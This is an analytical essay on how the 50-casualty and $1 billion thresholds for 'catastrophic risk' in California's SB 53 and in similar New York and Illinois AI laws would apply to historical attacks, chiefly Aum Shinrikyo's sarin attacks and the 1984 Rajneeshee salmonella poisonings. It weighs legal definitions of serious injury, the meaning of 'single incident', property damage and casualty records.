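# Past chemical, biological and radiological attacks and the fifty-person threshold in AI law

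## What the law counts and how to test a past attack against it

A CBR attack is a deliberate attack with a chemical, biological or radiological agent, such as a nerve gas, a bacterium or a radioactive substance. Such attacks are relevant to new American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the large companies that build these models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". All three states define that risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

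The best-known CBR attacks by non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's direction) each killed fewer than 15 people, well below the figure of 50. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, killing nobody. Members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax went to American news organisations and two senators. At least one of these attacks may well have been catastrophic in the legal sense, because the laws cover injuries and property as well as deaths. How many qualify depends on a few terms that the legislatures left undefined.

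### The definition in SB 53

California's governor approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

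An incident can meet the law's threshold for harm in either of two ways. It passes the casualty test if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the dollar test if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Casualties and dollar losses cannot be combined to reach the threshold, so an attack with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage passes neither test.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does something the definition lists. For CBR attacks, the relevant item is "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The list also covers cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, as well as models that evade the control of their developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere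 in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

"More than 50" means at least 51 people, counting the dead and the seriously injured together and each person once. The phrase could also be read as two separate tests, more than 50 dead or more than 50 seriously injured, but the result would be the same. A person who dies of poisoning has also suffered a serious injury, so an attack with 30 dead and 30 others seriously injured reaches 60 on either reading. The Legislature also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours the single total.

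Summaries of the law often leave out the injured. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A page later, the same analysis gives the definition correctly, including serious injuries. The committee's analysis of an earlier draft, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, contains the same error with the higher figure that the bill then had. Its synopsis refers to "more than 100 deaths", while its body covers death of or serious injury to more than 100 people.

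The press has also understated the threshold. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the news outlet's short guide to the bill, puts it at "the death or injury of 50 or more people". This lowers the number by one, which hardly matters, but it also drops the word "serious", which matters a great deal in a mass poisoning because most people who fall ill recover quickly. Counting any injury would make 50 upset stomachs a catastrophe, while counting only deaths would exclude an attack that put a thousand people in intensive care. Either error can skew an argument about whether a past attack met the threshold before anyone has looked at the evidence.

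Testing a past attack against the law involves deciding what counts as one incident, counting the dead and seriously injured without counting anyone twice, applying the dollar test, and then considering the model's role separately. Each step requires interpreting the law. Courts may not settle these questions soon, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Until they do, developers who write risk assessments under the act have to decide for themselves.

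### Fixing the incident

Casualties and damage outside the incident do not count, so its boundaries must be settled first. SB 53 does not define "single incident". The limit must apply to both casualties and property damage, although the phrase directly follows the words about property, and a very literal reader might apply it to property alone and add up casualties across any number of attacks. The requirement that a model assisted with a weapon is attached to the same phrase, so if the phrase did not cover casualties, they would count even if no model had played a part.

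There are at least three ways to draw the boundary around a past attack. The narrowest treats each release of an agent, at one place and one time, as a separate incident. On that reading, the Tokyo subway attack, in which Aum members released sarin on five trains in one morning, was five incidents, and it would meet the threshold only if at least one train had more than 50 casualties. Hardly anyone would describe the attack that way. A more natural boundary groups all the releases that people carry out together under one plan, which makes Tokyo a single incident. The widest covers a whole campaign, meaning everything the same people do with the same agent for the same purpose, even with gaps of days or weeks. The choice between the second and third boundaries hardly affects Tokyo, but it matters for the anthrax letters, which were mailed on two dates three weeks apart, and for the Oregon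 poisonings, which struck several restaurants over a period of weeks. It could also matter for Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as a whole, since the group used sarin in both Matsumoto and Tokyo, nine months apart.

The drafting history gives some support to a narrow boundary. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text leaves out "course of conduct", a phrase that would cover a campaign of poisonings on almost any reading. At one stage, the cyberattack provision of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to harm "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the same committee's *SB 1047* (2024). California's drafters therefore knew how to write a rule that adds related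 attacks together, and a lawyer who wanted to count the anthrax mailings separately would argue that the Legislature chose not to.

The opposing argument starts from the weapons the definition covers. One release of a contagious disease could make people ill for months in many countries, and limiting the incident to one room on one day would exclude nearly all of them. The Legislature named biological attacks among its concerns in the act's opening findings, so an incident must at least include everything that follows from a release, including delayed and distant casualties. Whether a second release belongs to the same incident remains unsettled, because the direction to construe the act liberally and the deleted words support opposite answers.

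The definition refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model" that gives expert-level help, so the help itself could also be what makes several attacks one incident. This reading has no equivalent in past attacks. If a model helped someone make one stock of a weapon, and that person used it in two cities in different months, the harm in both cities would trace back to the same assistance. The reading suits a law about AI developers, since the developer's contribution took place once. But it is hard to limit, because two unconnected groups might receive similar help from the same model in the same week, and few people would call their attacks one incident.

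For most past attacks, two casualty counts are enough, one for the coordinated operation and one for the campaign. The law's undefined phrase "single incident" affects the result only if one count meets the threshold and the other doesn't. In that case, the result depends on what the phrase means, which casualty records can't settle.

### Counting the dead and the seriously injured

The death toll is usually the most reliable number in the record, but later sources can give a higher toll than earlier ones because some poisoning victims survive for years with severe brain damage and then die. These later deaths do not change the combined count of deaths and serious injuries if the victims were already counted as seriously injured, but they matter to anyone who misreads the law as counting only deaths. The definition refers to "people" without further description, so rescue workers, hospital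 staff and the attackers themselves count if they die or are seriously injured.

The injured are harder to count than the dead, because SB 53's definitions section has no entry for "serious injury" and its other provisions do not use the phrase consistently. Some of the events that a developer must report involve "death or bodily injury", with no requirement that the injury be serious. A rule about urgent disclosure refers to "serious physical injury". The word "serious" must exclude some bodily injuries, or the Legislature would have had no reason to use both expressions. The casualty test omits "bodily" and "physical", so it could also cover psychological injury. Survivors of a gas attack can suffer from post-traumatic stress for many years, and a lawyer could argue that the wording includes them. The drafters are at least as likely to have overlooked psychological injury as to have meant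 to include it.

Illness must count as injury under this statute, although everyday speech separates the two. The definition expressly covers biological weapons, which harm people by making them ill. If infections did not count as injuries, a biological attack could pass the casualty test only by killing 51 people.

Other parts of California law define comparable phrases. None of these definitions governs SB 53, but a court or developer looking for a meaning might well borrow one.

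Section 6302 of the Labor Code, part of the state's workplace safety law, defines a "serious injury or illness" as one that requires inpatient hospitalisation for something other than medical observation or diagnostic testing, or that involves an amputation, the loss of an eye or a serious degree of permanent disfigurement. In a mass poisoning, whether a victim meets this definition depends almost entirely on hospital admission. This makes the definition easy to apply to past attacks, because health authorities tend to record how many patients hospitals admitted. But admission depends on the hospital as well as the patient, since a cautious hospital with empty beds admits people whom an overwhelmed one sends home.

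Section 243 of the Penal Code, on battery, defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition. Its examples are loss of consciousness, concussion, a broken bone, protracted loss or impairment of the function of a limb or organ, a wound that needs extensive stitching, and serious disfigurement. Whether an injury qualifies depends on the victim's physical condition, regardless of where treatment took place. Applying the definition to a past attack requires clinical descriptions of the victims, which often exist for only some of them.

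The Penal Code also uses a looser phrase, "great bodily injury", in section 12022.7, which lengthens the sentences of offenders who inflict it. The section defines the phrase as a significant or substantial physical injury and leaves the jury to decide whether a particular injury qualifies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the phrase in its provision on models that act with limited human oversight, but SB 53's casualty test does not.

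For poisonings and infections, the Penal Code's battery definition is generally the strictest of these. A patient who spends three days on a drip with severe food poisoning and recovers fully has a serious illness under the workplace rule, but it is doubtful that they suffered a serious impairment of physical condition, as the Penal Code requires. Some people meet the Penal Code's test but not the workplace one. Someone who faints after breathing a toxic gas and goes home the same evening has lost consciousness, which is on the Penal Code's list, but was never an inpatient. A survivor with lasting nerve damage who never went to hospital would also meet only the Penal Code's test. None of the definitions covers a person whose only harm from radiation exposure is a raised risk of cancer, at least until the disease appears.

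Once a definition is in place, the sum is simple. If *D* is the number of dead, *S* the number of people who at some point met the definition of serious injury, and *B* the number who appear in both groups because they were injured first and died later, then

combined count = *D* + *S* − *B*.

Suppose an attack kills 12 people and hospitals admit 45 as inpatients, including 8 of the 12 who died. The correct count is 12 + 45 − 8 = 49, which fails the casualty test by two. It is easy to forget to subtract the 8, which gives 57 and a pass. Now suppose that only 20 of the 37 surviving inpatients had a serious physical impairment, and that another 300 people were treated and went home, 20 of whom had briefly lost consciousness. Under the battery definition the count is 12 + 20 + 20 = 52, so the same attack passes. That definition is generally stricter, but it gives the higher count here because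 it includes people who lost consciousness and were not admitted.

Often nobody has published how many of the admitted patients died. The count is then at least the larger of *D* and *S* and at most their sum. An attack with more than 50 serious injuries passes however many of the injured later died, and an attack whose two figures add up to 50 or fewer fails. One has to trace individual patients only in the remaining cases. In the example above, the limits are 45 and 57, so the result would be unknown without the overlap between deaths and admissions.

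After a mass poisoning, newspapers most often print the total number of people who sought medical help, including those with mild symptoms and those who came because they were afraid. This total is an upper limit on the number of living victims who reached a doctor. If that number plus the dead does not exceed 50, the attack almost certainly fails the casualty test. A total in the thousands strongly suggests that more than 50 people were seriously hurt, but someone still has to check how many people hospitals admitted and in what condition.

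### Applying the dollar test

An attack that causes too few casualties can still meet the law's dollar threshold. Biological and radiological agents can make a building unusable while hurting few people, so this threshold matters for such attacks. The difficulty is deciding which costs count as "damage to, or loss of, property".

SB 53 clarifies this a little by defining property as "tangible or intangible property" and excluding the loss of value of equity. A fall in airline shares after an attack therefore does not count, however large. Contaminated furniture that has to be destroyed clearly counts. The cost of cleaning a contaminated building very probably does too, since repair cost is an ordinary measure of damage.

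Other losses are harder to classify. The owner of a building that stays closed for two years has lost the use of it, and one can fairly call that a temporary loss of property. Lost business is harder to count as property loss. Medical treatment, police overtime, the criminal investigation and new security equipment are economic costs of an attack, but they are hardly damage to property. Published estimates of what an attack cost tend to combine all these items, so a total above $1 billion may include much less than $1 billion in losses that the definition covers.

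The equity exclusion is an argument for a generous reading, because nobody would have needed to exclude a fall in share prices if the phrase covered only physical damage and cleaning bills. But the same definition applies to cyberattacks and theft, where the property is often data or money in an account, so the word "intangible" has a purpose even if lost business does not count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed the exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, which suggests it was meant to reassure them. The July 2025 draft used the phrase "damage to rights in money or property", which was later changed. An unexpected hospital bill is closer to damage to a right in money than to loss of property, so the change counts somewhat against the generous reading, though I would not put much weight on it.

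SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion damage threshold for inflation, so the threshold's real value falls over time. The dollar amounts in SB 1047 would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. Damage from an old attack can be measured in the prices of the day or in current prices. Current prices seem better, because the test is whether the same attack would meet the threshold now. American consumer prices have risen by more than 80 per cent since 2001, so damage of about $550 million in that year corresponds to roughly $1 billion today.

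### The model's part

No frontier model existed when Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshees or the sender of the anthrax letters acted, so strictly none of their attacks could meet the definition, whatever the casualties. A historical test can show only whether the harm was large enough, assuming a model had helped. That assumption is best kept separate from the casualty count, because the size of an attack reveals little about how much help the attackers had or needed. The definition also concerns a risk rather than an outcome, so an attack that hurt few people may still have followed from a serious risk.

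In a future case, the model's role would also be hard to assess. Its help must be "expert-level", but the Legislature did not specify what kind of expert or how complete the help must be. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, which allows for other causes. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave that state's law its present form, explicitly leaves a developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

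The exclusion for public information may prove the most contested part. It resembles the idea of uplift, which is the added ability to cause harm that someone gains from an AI system, but it concerns where else the information is available. A model that explains published material to a beginner, answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes might provide a good deal of uplift, yet its developer could reply that everything in the answers was already public. Much would then depend on the words "in a substantially similar form", since scattered papers and a single tailored explanation arguably differ in form. The California Legislature had used a different standard in SB 1047, which required the information to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". Material that only a specialist could find would not have met that standard, but it might qualify for the exclusion in SB 53.

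### The other figures

All three states now set the threshold at more than 50 people, but other American texts from the past few years set different ones, so an attack can meet one threshold but not another.

As first passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, quotes that wording, and *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary from the law firm Hunton, gives the same casualty figure. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the text close to California's, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

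Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version that went through the chamber before signature set thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted definition kept both thresholds and calls it "virtually identical" to the definitions in California and New York.

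| Text | Casualty figure | Smallest count that passes | Property figure for a CBR attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "mass casualties" | not stated | none |
| SB 53, California, draft of July 2025 | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | 101 | more than $1 billion |
| SB 53, California, as enacted in September 2025 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | 51 | more than $1 billion |
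| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | 100 | at least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in March 2026 (in force 1 January 2027) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | 51 | more than $1 billion |
| SB 315, Illinois (in force 1 January 2027) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | 51 | more than $1 billion |

SB 1047's provision on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required mass casualties. The alternative of $500 million in damage, often described as part of the bill's general standard, applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by models under limited human oversight. An attack that contaminated a city district but injured only a handful of people would therefore have had to qualify under a final provision on "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not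 say how many casualties counted as mass casualties. Emergency services generally use the term for any event with more patients than local hospitals and ambulances can handle, which in a small town could mean far fewer than 50.

A threshold of 100 will seldom give a different result from one of 101. The choice between 51 and 100 matters more, because an attack with a few deaths and several dozen hospital admissions falls between them. For such an attack, changing either the number in the statute or the meaning of "serious injury" can reverse the result.

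The threshold of 50 may not change for some time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act will publish annual reports from 2028 and can use them to recommend changes to any part of the law, including the figure of 50.

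## Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga circle in 1984, and it became a registered religious corporation in 1989. That November, members murdered a lawyer who had criticised the group, along with his wife and one-year-old son. *オウム真理教について*, a short history of the group by Kanagawa Prefectural Police, traces its further radicalisation partly to 1990, when all 25 of its candidates lost in a general election. The group later built a weapons programme that produced sarin.

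The attack in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, grew out of a land dispute that went to court after residents opposed Aum's plan to build there. Japan's Ministry of Justice states in *松本サリン事件（平成６年６月２７日）* that Asahara feared Aum would lose a ruling expected in July 1994 and ordered an attack on the judges and their neighbours. On 27 June, members released sarin near court staff housing.

Nine months later, the group expected a police raid, after news reports had linked it to several crimes. Asahara ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway to prevent the raid, as the Ministry of Justice's *地下鉄サリン事件（平成７年３月２０日）* recounts. During the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995, five members released sarin in five carriages on three lines that pass through Kasumigaseki station.

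### Tokyo's dead and injured

According to the Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo attack killed 13 people, and a fourteenth died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. Many medical papers still give the earlier toll of 12. On deaths alone, the attack falls 37 short of the 51 needed to meet the casualty test. Reading SB 53 to cover only deaths would therefore exclude what the Japanese news agency Kyodo describes as still Japan's worst terrorist attack.

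Far more than 50 people were injured, but most had mild symptoms, and the totals below do not show how severe the injuries were. The ministry's figure of more than 5,800 covers people whom the authorities had recognised by March 2010 under a relief law for Aum's victims, so it leaves out anyone who never applied. Across all eight crimes that the law covers, 424 victims or relatives declined to claim, saying they did not want to think about what had happened, and the police could not reach another 75. The police identified 6,286 victims of the subway attack, according to a news report that the Cult Education Institute republished. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, a follow-up study, puts the number who filed injury reports with the police at 6,226.

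### The severe cases

Accounts of the attack often divide the more serious cases into 17 critical, 37 severe and 984 moderate. The first two groups total 54, the number of severe poisonings reported in *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005), a medical review that also reports 984 moderate cases and 12 deaths. Byers's *Deliberate chemical attack* (2014) also gives 54 severe cases, but 980 moderate ones, which looks like rounding. The University of Pittsburgh's teaching slides, *Sarin Attack in the Tokyo Subway System*, list 53 people as seriously injured.

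A difference of one patient is not surprising, because a patient's class could depend on who made the assessment and when. *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) describes an ambulance control centre in total confusion. Ambulance crews took 688 victims to hospital, while more than 4,000 others walked, took taxis or got lifts from passing drivers. Most victims never received a triage tag, the label that records how urgently a patient needs care. Some patients whom crews first judged to be mild cases got worse on the way. The fire department did not know until midnight how many patients the hospitals had admitted, or where.

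It matters more whether the 54 severe cases include the people who died. If doctors classed patients on arrival, some of the 54 may have died afterwards. If the classes cover only survivors, the deaths must be added. The wording of the 2005 review fits either reading. The count of dead and severely poisoned people is therefore at least 54, if all the dead were among the severe cases. Counting the 12 early deaths separately raises it to 66, and the thirteenth death could raise it to 67. The fourteenth adds nothing, because that person was ill for 25 years before dying and was almost certainly already among the severe cases. The range is then 54 to 67, or 53 to 66 with the Pittsburgh figure.

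The true figure is probably above the low end of the range. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of earlier research, cites a study that recorded two deaths at a subway station. Hospitals may never have classified people who died there.

Every figure in the range meets a threshold of more than 50, though the lowest do so only narrowly. If the 54 include all the dead, a court that rejected four cases as not serious enough would reduce the count to 50, and the attack would no longer meet the threshold. With the Pittsburgh figure, three rejections would be enough.

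Severe poisoning with a nerve agent should qualify as a serious injury even under the Penal Code's strict battery definition. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues report in *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* that five patients reached St. Luke's International Hospital after their breathing or heart had stopped. Two died and three recovered completely, but an injury can be serious even if the patient fully recovers.

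The battery definition may also include some of the 984 moderate cases, since it covers loss of consciousness and a patient whom doctors considered moderately poisoned could still have passed out. Only a few would need to qualify to put the result beyond doubt. At a threshold of 100, the dead and severe cases fall 33 to 46 people short, so the attack would meet the threshold only if roughly one in every 20 to 30 of the moderate cases also had a serious injury.

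### Hospital admissions

If hospital admission makes an injury serious, the Tokyo attack meets a threshold of 50 or 100 on one hospital's figures alone. Ohbu and colleagues report that St. Luke's saw 641 victims on the day and admitted 106 of them in addition to the five critical patients, for a total of 111. At least ten of the 12 people in the early death toll died elsewhere, so the combined count of deaths and serious injuries is at least 121, before including survivors admitted to other hospitals.

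California's workplace definition excludes hospital stays for observation or testing. This could matter at St. Luke's, because the 106 patients had mild to moderate symptoms and some may have stayed as a precaution. But the five critical patients and the ten deaths elsewhere total 15, so the count would reach 51 if only 36 of the 106 stayed for treatment, and 100 if 85 did. Counting admissions at other hospitals would reduce the number needed from St. Luke's in both cases.

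St. Luke's released the other 530 of its 641 patients after six hours of observation, so counting every patient as a serious casualty would have inflated the total almost sixfold. Many hospital workers also fell ill from contact with contaminated patients, and Okumura and colleagues report that 135 of the 1,364 ambulance staff who went to the stations needed treatment. These hospital and ambulance workers add to the count only if their injuries were serious.

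### Japan's own classes of injury

Japan's 2008 relief law, the *オウム真理教犯罪被害者等を救済するための給付金の支給に関する法律*, provides an official measure of serious injury for these attacks. It sets payments for victims of eight Aum crimes according to how badly each victim was harmed.

| Harm | Payment (yen) |
|---|---|
| Death | 20 million |
| Disability that requires care | 30 million |
| Other severe disability | 20 million |
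| Other lasting disability | 5 million |
| Injury or illness with treatment lasting a month or more | 1 million |
| Other injury or illness with at least one day of treatment | 100,000 |

The law calls the fifth class "serious" injury or illness. A count of everyone above the bottom row would be the best available substitute for a Californian definition, because officials assessed victims one by one and could draw on medical and workers' compensation records. The official total of more than 5,800 injured is so large because a single day of treatment was enough to be counted in the bottom row.

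The number of people in each class does not seem to be public, but it can be partly inferred from the total paid. By the time applications closed, the government had paid 2,806 million yen to 5,857 people for all eight crimes, according to the report on the Cult Education Institute's site. The crimes had killed 26 people by then, so payments for deaths came to at most 520 million yen. Paying everyone else the minimum would have cost about 583 million. The remaining 1,700 million or so must have gone to people in the higher classes of injury.

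Nobody could receive more than 29.9 million yen above the minimum, so at least 57 people must have been in those classes. If they all received the 1 million yen for a month or more of treatment, there were about 1,900. The lower figure is hard to believe because all 57 people would have to have had disabilities that needed care. A mixture of awards would put the total in the hundreds. Most of those people were probably in the Tokyo attack, which accounts for 6,286 of the 6,583 victims that the police identified. This estimate relies on totals that don't separate the two attacks, but it suggests that the Tokyo attack would meet a threshold of 50 people under the Japanese definition, and probably one of 100.

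The dollar test makes no difference here. The victims of all Aum's crimes were together due 3.8 billion yen in compensation, or tens of millions of dollars, and it was for death and injury rather than property. The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, decontaminated the stations and trains, and that work could not plausibly have cost close to $1 billion.

### Lasting illness and trauma

Ohbu and colleagues found that the physical signs of poisoning disappeared within a few weeks, while psychological problems lasted longer. In *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), a companion to the paper on the ambulance response, doctors at St. Luke's recommended long-term monitoring of survivors, ideally under the Japanese government. In practice, a non-profit organisation, the Recovery Support Center, did much of this work. It began annual surveys and free medical checks in 2000.

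The center's 2023 survey covered about 200 victims. Kyodo reports that 24.1 per cent of them probably had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), judging by their answers to 22 questions. In 2000 the rates were 26.7 per cent for men and 38.8 per cent for women, and in 2010 they were 20.3 and 45.5 per cent. In 2023, 56 per cent also had difficulty focusing their eyes, 44 per cent tired easily and 26 per cent had numbness in their hands and legs.

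These percentages do not apply to the thousands of victims who did not take part, because people with continuing problems have more reason to attend a medical check. A questionnaire score is also not a diagnosis. Age accounts for some of the physical complaints, since a commuter who was 25 in 1995 was 53 at the time of the survey, and many people that age have trouble focusing their eyes without ever having been exposed to sarin.

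The survey can still support a modest minimum for trauma, since about 48 respondents probably had PTSD nearly three decades after the attack. If PTSD is a serious injury and none of the 48 was severely poisoned, adding them to the lowest count of dead and severely poisoned people gives 102, which is above a threshold of 100. An overlap of three people would reduce the total to 99. Counting trauma is therefore unlikely to change Tokyo's result under the present threshold, but it could decide whether the attack meets a threshold of 100 if hospital admissions are not counted.

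Japanese laws differ on whether trauma counts. The relief law for Aum's victims covers only physical harm, but the country's general compensation scheme for crime victims also covers mental illness, according to Okayama Prefecture's guide, *犯罪被害給付制度*. The scheme normally treats an injury or illness as serious only if it requires at least a month of treatment and three days in hospital. For PTSD and similar conditions, it replaces the hospital stay with three days in which the victim was unable to work or study. A similar rule would let a court applying SB 53 include disabling trauma without counting everyone the attack frightened.

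Better figures for the physical harm may still be possible. The Japan Poison Information Center's *東京地下鉄サリン事件等におけるカルテ等の救護・医療対応記録のアーカイブ化とレファレンス機能構築に向けた実証研究* (2021) reports on a project to archive medical records from the subway attack and make them available for reference. Patient records could show how many of the dead were among the 54 and how many admitted patients received more than observation.

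### Matsumoto

Matsumoto is the closer case. The Ministry of Justice gives eight people killed and about 140 injured, again counting those recognised under the relief law by March 2010. Other totals are higher. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* cites a study in which 272 people, including eight rescuers, were treated on the day. The 2005 review gives some 600 people exposed, and the follow-up study of Tokyo survivors mentions about 660 injured. These figures differ widely but don't necessarily contradict each other, because a person could breathe in some sarin without needing treatment that day, or need treatment and not apply for relief 14 years later.

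The Matsumoto attack killed eight people, far fewer than 51, so whether it meets the threshold depends on how many survivors were seriously injured. According to the 2005 review, six hospitals admitted 58 people and seven others died outside hospital, for a total of 65. The attack therefore meets the threshold if hospital admission makes an injury serious.

The Matsumoto attack passes the threshold by less than it first appears to. If 15 of the 58 people admitted to hospital were there only for observation, the workplace definition would exclude them, reducing the count to 50. The review also describes all 58 as having recovered, which makes a large number of lasting injuries less likely. To pass under the stricter battery definition, at least 43 survivors would need to qualify, or about three-quarters of those admitted, unless some who went home also met the definition. In Tokyo, doctors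 considered only about one in 20 of the moderate and severe cases to be severe. Matsumoto may have been different, since the sarin killed a larger share of the people it reached, but the attack still seems unlikely to pass under the battery definition.

Hospital admissions alone would not bring the Matsumoto attack to a threshold of 100, even if all of them counted. The attack could meet that threshold only if most of the roughly 140 people with recognised injuries were seriously hurt, but many of them needed only a single day of treatment for their injuries to be recognised.

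| What counts towards the total | Tokyo | Matsumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 14: fails at 50 and 100 | 8: fails at 50 and 100 |
| Deaths and severe poisoning | 54 to 67: passes at 50, fails at 100 | no count of severe cases; probably fails at 50 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions | at least 121: passes at 50 and 100 | 65 or 66: passes at 50, fails at 100 |
| Deaths and all recognised injuries | more than 5,800: passes at 50 and 100 | about 148: passes at 50 and 100 |

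The last row applies only to the misreading of SB 53 that drops the word "serious".

### Victims who die years later

Matsumoto's eighth victim died years after the attack, and the 2005 review still gives a toll of seven. The later death is not a reason to add one to the total of 65, because a person who dies of sarin poisoning after years of illness was seriously injured from the start. If hospitals admitted that victim in 1994, the victim is already among the 58 admitted, and the count is 8 + 58 − 1 = 65. In that case, the review was wrong to describe all 58 as recovered.

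The eighth victim was so badly affected that they were probably among the 58. If they were not, the count would rise to 66, which would not change the result. The same reasoning applies to Tokyo's fourteenth death.

If a rule counted only deaths, an attack could stay at 50 deaths for decades and then cross the threshold when one long-term patient died, even though the original harm had not changed. Counting serious injuries too mostly avoids this, provided that someone identified the badly injured survivors at the time. It works less well for illnesses that first appear years later, because the first count would have missed those patients.

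### One incident or two

Most people would call the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks two incidents. They took place nine months apart and had different immediate aims. Aum attacked Matsumoto to stop judges from ruling against it in a land case, and Tokyo to stop the police from raiding it. The Tokyo attack was a response to events that had not yet happened at the time of the Matsumoto attack. The two might still count as one if "single incident" is read to include a campaign, since the same group used the same agent in both cities.

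Japan's relief law offers support both for treating the two attacks as separate and for treating them as one. Its list of eight crimes includes them as separate items, each with its own date. But its opening article attributes Aum's indiscriminate attacks to a common purpose of promoting an ideology that included the violent destruction of the state's governing institutions. Someone who defines a campaign by its participants' ultimate goal could therefore count Matsumoto and Tokyo as one. The same reasoning would also include the group's individual murders, which would leave the word "single" with little meaning.

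At the present threshold of fifty, counting the two attacks as one incident would change the result only for Matsumoto, because Tokyo's casualties pass the threshold alone. At a threshold of 100, combining them could have a larger effect, since neither attack reaches 100 alone if only deaths and severe cases count. Tokyo's dead and severely poisoned, together with Matsumoto's eight dead, total between 62 and 75, so the combined attacks would reach 100 with 25 to 38 serious injuries among Matsumoto's survivors.

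Counting the Tokyo attack as five incidents, one for each train, would also affect the result. The attack left 1,038 people moderately or severely poisoned, so if each case traces back to one train, at least one train accounts for at least 208 of them. That train would pass either threshold if moderate poisoning counts as serious injury. If only death and severe poisoning count, one train would need to account for at least 51 of the 54 to 67 victims, which is hardly credible because Okumura and colleagues list 15 affected stations.

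## The Rajneeshee salmonella poisonings

In the Oregon poisonings of 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made about 750 people ill with salmonella. Nobody died, and hospitals admitted at least 45 people, six short of the 51 that the casualty test requires. Both of Aum's sarin attacks met that test on hospital admissions alone.

### The plot against a county election

Rajneesh's followers arrived in Wasco County, Oregon, in 1981, bought a large ranch and built the town of Rajneeshpuram on it. They soon fell out with neighbouring ranchers and with county officials over matters such as building permits. By 1984 the commune's leaders wanted control of the county government. Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary, recruited homeless people from around the country who could register to vote, hoping to win two seats on the county commission, according to the Oregon History Project's *Ma Anand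 Sheela*.

The leaders also wanted fewer of their opponents to vote. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes a plan to make residents too sick to go to the polls, with the September poisonings as a trial run. The target was The Dalles, the county seat, where about 10,500 of the county's 21,000 people lived, according to Török and colleagues' *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (1997). Probably no more than a dozen leaders knew the whole plan, according to a 2009 post on Oxford University Press's blog.

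The scheme failed. Oregon officials asked new voters whether they meant to stay and turned many away, and county turnout reached a record 92 per cent, according to *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records*, Archives West's guide to the commune's legal papers. The larger poisoning planned for election day never took place.

### How the attack passed for a natural outbreak

The local health department received its first complaint on 17 September 1984, from someone who had eaten at a restaurant. A laboratory identified salmonella four days later, and on 25 September health officials called in the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Its investigators reported their preliminary findings in a letter of 18 January 1985, which appears in the Congressional Record's *The Town That Was Poisoned/Centers for Disease Control* (1985). They found "no epidemiologic evidence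 to suggest deliberate contamination" and thought restaurant staff might have contaminated the food.

The investigators' suspicion of the staff was reasonable given the evidence they had. Most of the ill customers had eaten from salad bars, but no food item or supplier was common to all ten affected restaurants, and the town's water was clean. Customers fell ill in two waves. At eight restaurants they fell ill only in the second, and at seven of those at least one employee had been ill by 20 September, before cases in that wave rose sharply. But the investigators admitted they could not tell where the employees had caught the infection.

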